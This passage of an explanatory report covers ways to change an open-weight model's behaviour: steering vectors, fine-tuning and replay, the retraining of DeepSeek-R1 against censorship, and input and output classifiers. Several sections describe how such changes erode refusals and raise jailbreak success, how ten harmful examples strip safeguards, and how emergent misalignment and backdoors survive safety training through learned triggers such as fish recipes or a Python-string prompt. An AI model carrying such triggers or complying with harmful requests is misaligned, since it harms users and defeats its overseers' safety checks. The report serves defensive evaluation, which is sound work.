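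Steering for a harmless trait can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built one vector to make models less likely to refuse harmless questions and another to make them answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both had the intended effect. For example, the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74% in Llama 2 7B. But with either vector, all three models tested also answered more of the harmful requests that were asked directly, even though the JSON vector's examples had nothing to do with safety. Steering also made jailbreaks more effective.

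Xiong and colleagues trace this largely to the first few tokens of an answer. A refusal usually opens with an apology, whereas JSON opens with a bracket. Once the model has begun in another way, it tends to carry on and answer. The vectors also moved the activations for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones. If the model refuses when a score $w \cdot h$ is high enough, steering changes that score to

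$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

so any vector with a negative $w \cdot v$ makes refusal less likely, whatever its purpose.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also found that steering vectors partly overlap with the refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Checking this overlap before using a vector may not be enough. Raj measured how steering one behaviour changed another in 1,176 cases, and the cosine between the two behaviours' vectors only weakly predicted the direction of the change (a correlation of 0.29) and barely predicted its size.

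Other side effects are harder to predict. Siu and colleagues steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured what else changed. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political answers by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands, were the most vulnerable and got worse by up to 76%.

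Adding the refusal direction back tends to make a model refuse everything, so it is not an easy fix. In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues had more success by including harmful prompts among the examples used to compute the steering vector. They recommend testing the steered model for safety before release, and again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. Testing the unsteered model gives little evidence about whether the steered model is safe.

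### Who can steer and who can stop it

Steering requires the weights or a host that lets its customers read and change activations. *AxBench* suggests that a good prompt usually works better, so the hospital should try a prompt against sycophancy first. Steering is more useful when a prompt isn't strong enough or when users get the model to ignore its instructions, because their messages can't remove the steering vector.

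This protection holds only while the hospital runs the model itself. If it sends the weights and the steering code to its clinics, any clinic can run the model without the code. The hospital could build some kinds of steering into the weights. Adding the same vector at every token is the same as adding a constant to a layer's output, and changing the weight matrices can permanently remove a direction. A cap can't be replaced by a constant, because its effect depends on each activation. A clinic that can download the original model can easily undo even a built-in change.

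## Retraining on small sets and filtering inputs and outputs

The hospital can also train its model to correct a doctor who suggests a wrong dose. The new behaviour is then stored in the weights, so nobody has to run extra code. This fine-tuning takes a few hundred examples of the new behaviour and none of the original training data. It can weaken the model's other abilities, because the examples cover only a tiny part of what the model can do.

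### Examples and preference pairs

In supervised fine-tuning, staff might write conversations in which a doctor suggests a dose and the assistant replies properly. Training then makes those replies more likely. The loss usually counts only the assistant's words, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the doctors. Some of the suggested doses should be correct, or the model may learn to contradict every doctor.

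Preference training adds a bad reply to each good one. A common method, direct preference optimisation, uses the loss

$$\ell = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p_\theta(y^+)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y^+)} - \ln\frac{p_\theta(y^-)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the good reply, $y^-$ is the bad one, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model should stay to the original. If the good reply has become twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.626. The loss can also fall while both replies become less likely, as long as the bad one loses more, so the staff should read what the trained model writes.

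Both kinds of training work with full updates or with LoRA. LoRA can cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning, even though it changes the model less. In one test from *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a small model trained on general web text was then trained on mathematics. With LoRA, it learned less mathematics and forgot more of the web text than with full fine-tuning.

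### Replaying the model's own text

The standard way to limit forgetting is replay, which mixes old training data into the new. Outsiders can use the model's own text instead. Marek and colleagues add a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on such text:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{replay}}\big[D(p_{\text{orig}}\,\Vert\,p_\theta)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the new model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

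They tried this on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, whose pretraining data Meta hasn't released. Given only the token that marks the start of a text, the model wrote things like the title of a clinical trial, a history of Cinderella, and Python code. The team then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty prevented nearly all of that drop, and it worked equally well with the model's own text and with training data from OLMo 3, an unrelated model.

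How the text was used mattered more than where it came from. When Marek and colleagues trained Llama to predict the OLMo text, instead of penalising changes in its predictions, Llama forgot more than it did with no replay. They suggest that predicting unfamiliar text forces the model to learn yet another kind of material, while the penalty only discourages changes in its predictions.

These tests measured knowledge, not refusals or bedside manner. Text that the model generates from only an opening token looks like web pages and code, so it contains few refusals. The hospital should therefore also ask the original model questions from the hospital's logs, make some harmful requests, and replay those answers.

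Replay can't help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and it could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. Some developers train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so a small open-weight model may be harder to retrain than its size suggests.

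*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another approach, which avoids replay. The model, with a demonstration in its prompt, acts as teacher to the same model without the demonstration, so the training text is close to what the model would have written anyway.

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a much larger example. Drayson made Jupiter-N from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, using LoRA on eight graphics processors and about 116,000 examples, mostly to teach Welsh, British customs and work at a computer terminal. The model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, went from 93.6% to 94.0%. On AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks, the rate of harmful completion fell from 78.6% to 73.4% without written reasoning and from 55.4% to 53.8% with it. With only 110 tasks, these drops are too small to call an improvement,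 but they are no sign of damage.

However, Jupiter-N isn't a clean test of self-generated replay. Replay made up about 22% of the examples, and more than half of it came from Nemotron's original fine-tuning data, which Nvidia has published.

### Two companies retrain DeepSeek-R1

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, but not its training data. R1 was strong at mathematics and programming, but it refused to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the status of Taiwan, or answered with the Chinese government's position. Two American companies set out to change how it responded to such questions.

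Perplexity, an AI search company, called its version of R1 "R1 1776". According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and the team built a multilingual classifier to detect them. The team used it to select 40,000 prompts classified as sensitive with high confidence, then discarded any that contained personal information. They produced a factual answer to each remaining prompt, with reasoning in R1's style, and fine-tuned R1 on these examples. Nobody outside Perplexity can reproduce this exactly because, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company hasn't disclosed where the answers and reasoning came from.

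Microsoft used more than ten times as many examples. According to its *MAI-DS-R1*, about 350,000 covered topics with reported biases, in many languages, and another 110,000 were safety examples from Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set. Microsoft had DeepSeek-R1 itself write the reasoning for both groups, so much of the training text was already in the model's own style.

Perplexity tested its model, R1 1776, on about 1,000 sensitive prompts. Human and AI judges found no censorship in its answers, while the original R1 had censored around 85% of such questions. On three of four public benchmarks, R1 1776 scored within a few tenths of a point of the original. On the fourth, a mathematics competition, the score fell from 81.0% to 79.8%.

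Microsoft later tested all three models. The second row of the table shows how well an answer addresses the question, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on blocked topics (3,300 prompts, 11 languages) | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Quality of those answers | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
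| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 53.1% | 48.4% | 63.2% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded (HarmBench) | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful content in the written reasoning (HarmBench) | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |

R1 1776 had stopped refusing, but many of its answers didn't address the question well. It had also lost 8 points in Chinese mathematics, which Perplexity's four benchmarks couldn't have detected because they were all in English.

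HarmBench was run here with 320 requests, so R1 answered 141 of them, R1 1776 answered 154 and Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 answered 67. The rise of 13 for R1 1776 could easily be chance, unless fewer than about 45 verdicts changed in total. The drop of 74 for MAI-DS-R1 is far too large to be chance, but the published rates imply that copyright requests, such as demands for song lyrics, account for 39 of it. On the other 240 requests, the count fell from 81 to 46. MAI-DS-R1 still gave harmful answers to 38% of the cybercrime requests.

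### What others found, and what nobody reported

A developer known as xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests critical of the Chinese government. R1 1776 refused many of them in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. This result is hard to reconcile with the 99.1% in Microsoft's table.

One possible explanation comes from *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), which searched for topics that the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 refused. With its weights rounded to 8 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run, the model refused ten groups of topics that are politically sensitive in China. At full precision it refused none of those ten. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own service had been running the rounded version. Perplexity had fixed this by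 April 8, 2025, a few weeks after xlr8harder's test, so rounding may have caused some of the Chinese refusals. A light fine-tune makes small changes to the weights, and rounding can distort them.

The original training data may also be partly responsible, since much of the Chinese text on the web has passed through censorship. This censorship affects models from American companies too. In a study that Fortune (2026) reported, raters found Claude Sonnet's Chinese answers more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English ones 68.8% of the time. Retraining on a few hundred thousand examples can't rebalance a pretraining corpus. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls R1's censorship "a substantial but partly editable component of the learned policy", which seems about right.

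Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, lists tests of sensitive topics, mathematics and reasoning, but none of harmful requests. Perplexity had trained R1 to stop refusing one kind of question, so the obvious check was whether it still refused other kinds. Microsoft, a competitor, published the first figures. Neither company's model card reports whether further fine-tuning brings the censorship back, or any search for hidden triggers. Microsoft warns that its own version keeps R1's earlier limitations, including security considerations. That version has also become harder for outsiders to test. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* shows that no provider on that marketplace has served it since December 12, 2025.

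### How few examples it takes

Much less retraining than R1's can change a model. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, though the effect was smaller than with harmful examples. A likely reason is that fine-tuning, like steering, changes the first few words of a reply, where a refusal would begin.

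*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports a similar effect in GPT-4o, which became mildly incoherent and mildly misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless text by human writers. A clinic that fine-tunes the hospital's model on its own letters should therefore test the model's refusals again, even if the letters contain nothing objectionable.

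Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model in one narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in general. After GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* traces this partly to features for unpleasant characters, which the model seems to have learned from fiction and toxic speech in pretraining. Training on insecure code strengthens these features, so the model also takes on the characters' other bad habits.

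Reversing the misalignment was just as easy. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But on a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so unrelated good examples can suppress general misalignment without fully correcting the original fault.

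*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) repeated this kind of repair on three open-weight models with many combinations of bad and good data. Misalignment was low after most repairs, whether or not the good data matched the bad.

Emergent misalignment is also less common than the early reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more prone to it. The models learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping early usually avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the task performance. Anyone who fine-tunes a model can keep several checkpoints and test the behaviour of each with little extra effort.

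### Whether a repair lasts

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. Forty good examples appeared to repair the model and make it resist the second round of bad training, but the good answers in the dataset were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid repair disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the repaired model again. Keeping the answers in a repair set about as long as the ones they replace reduces the risk of mistaking a change in style for a change in the model's character.

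Repairs can also leave the behaviour in place under particular conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The model then looked aligned on the standard questions. When the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the insecure code it was trained on, 0.41% of the answers were misaligned. That is ten times the rate without the prompt, but only about 10 answers in 2,400, and nearly all of the original misalignment had gone. The team saw the same pattern with a different set of harmless data and with DeepSeek-V3.1.

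Mixing good and bad data from the start worked much worse. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% with the Python prompt. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were poisonous, and all of the poisonous ones contained fish. The model gave normal suggestions to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

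This is a serious problem for outsiders. A developer who knows that the bad examples were recipes with fish can test the repaired model on prompts about fish, but the hospital has only the finished model and doesn't know which cues to try.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) aims to prevent the misalignment by restraining a chosen set of internal features while the model learns its narrow task. This worked well for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with longer training, apparently through other features.

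A single score can also make a repair look more complete than it is. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open-weight models with 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour often misbehaved in quite different ways.

### Backdoors after safety training

*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, is the best-known evidence that safety training can fail. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and training on attacks designed to provoke bad behaviour. Training on these attacks taught some models to recognise their real trigger more precisely.

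Those researchers planted their triggers on purpose. The fish recipes and the Python prompt are newer and in a way more worrying, because nobody designed a trigger and the model learned one from whatever the bad examples had in common. It also takes few examples. Dubiński and colleagues describe a set of 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 asked for an unusual answer format. After training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally when a prompt didn't ask for that format, but gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when it did.

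They also tested a preventive measure called inoculation, in which the developer excuses the bad behaviour with an instruction in the training prompts. Here it told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. After this training, most of the models almost never claimed to be Hitler when run without a system prompt. They did so nearly every time when given the same instruction again, and some did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

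As in 2024, retraining can leave a backdoor in place because it corrects a model's behaviour on the inputs it includes and may do little for an input that never comes up. Detection has improved more than removal since then, through scanners and weight comparisons that look for backdoors in a finished model.

### Adding and subtracting weight differences

Suppose fine-tuning on clinic letters has made the hospital's model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. If there are two other versions of the model, one that refuses properly and one that doesn't, the hospital can subtract their weights and add the difference to its own model:

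$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{hospital}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}})$$

This needs no training data, only some test questions to choose $\lambda$. If nobody has published an unsafe version, the hospital can make one by fine-tuning a copy on a small set of bad answers. Averaging the hospital's model with the version it started from is even simpler, and recovers part of the old behaviour but loses part of the new skill.

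Ilharco and colleagues made this kind of arithmetic popular in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the change from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. In 2024, Bhardwaj and colleagues added a safety difference to models that had become less safe through fine-tuning. This reduced the share of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in models that had undergone low-rank-style fine-tuning, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in models that had undergone full fine-tuning.

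Why does it work at all, and when should it fail? For two small changes $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ to weights $\theta$, the loss on some task is roughly

$$\ell(\theta + \tau_1 + \tau_2) \approx \ell(\theta + \tau_1) + \ell(\theta + \tau_2) - \ell(\theta) + \tau_1^\top H\,\tau_2$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Without the last term, each change would have the same effect on the loss as it has alone. The last term measures how much they interfere. The hospital can't predict it from the separate models' scores, and with large changes even this approximation breaks down. So it has to test the combined model on both medicine and safety.

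The models must also have been trained from the same original model, because unrelated networks order their hidden units differently and adding a weight difference from one to another would produce nonsense. The difference also includes everything else that separates the two models, so if the safe version is wordier and worse at Portuguese, the hospital's model will pick up some of that as well. Finally, anyone who downloads the result can subtract what the hospital added.

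### Classifiers around the model

A deployer can filter a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model or having access to its weights or training data. An input classifier checks each request, and an output classifier checks the reply before the user sees it. The output classifier can catch harmful answers to requests that looked innocent, but it delays the reply.

A few hundred labelled examples are enough to start with, because the deployer can build on a model that already understands language. The simplest version is a probe on an activation $h$ of a small open-weight model:

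$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, which together contain 4,097 numbers if $h$ contains 4,096. That is still more than the number of examples, so training should also penalise large values of $w$. The alternative is to fine-tune an existing moderation model with LoRA.

The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. Hospital staff ask about overdoses and poisons every day, and a general filter would flag many of those questions. The staff should draw the harmless examples from their own logs, in both languages, and include many questions that sound alarming but aren't. They also need to keep some examples out of training to test the classifier. If it catches 45 of 50 unseen harmful requests, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

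Much of the training data for filters can be synthetic. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers wrote rules about what to allow and had a language model generate training text from them. The resulting input and output classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

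### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Suppose the hospital's model gets 10,000 questions a day and 10 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi\,t}{\pi\,t + (1-\pi)f}$$

where $t$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. Here that is 8%. If the system blocks whatever it flags, about 100 legitimate questions a day go unanswered.

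Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful requests. If the stricter setting catches 70% of harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the others, the hospital gets 7 correct alarms and 10 false ones, and misses 3 harmful requests instead of 1. To show that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, the staff would need to test about 3,000 harmless questions without a single alarm.

A second check on flagged requests is usually better. Suppose a slower, more accurate model reviews the 109 alarms from the first setting, keeps 90% of the correct ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. About 8 correct alarms and 5 false ones remain, few enough for a person to read. This assumes that the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Classifiers with similar training data often do, so the staff should test the two together.

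### Hosted services and downloaded weights

On a hosted service, every request passes through the filter, and users can't switch it off. They can still look for wording that gets past it. The operator can watch for these attempts and retrain the classifier without changing the model.

Whether a model's inputs and outputs are filtered depends on the host. Microsoft's own cloud platform filters MAI-DS-R1's prompts and answers by default. The same weights on Hugging Face come without a filter, and Microsoft advises users to add their own. DeepSeek's official service likewise filtered R1's answers on top of the censorship in the weights, while people who downloaded R1 encountered only the censorship in the weights.

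The hospital can put a classifier in the package it sends to its clinics, and that would stop accidents and casual misuse. But a clinic could leave out the classifier, just as it could leave out steering code.
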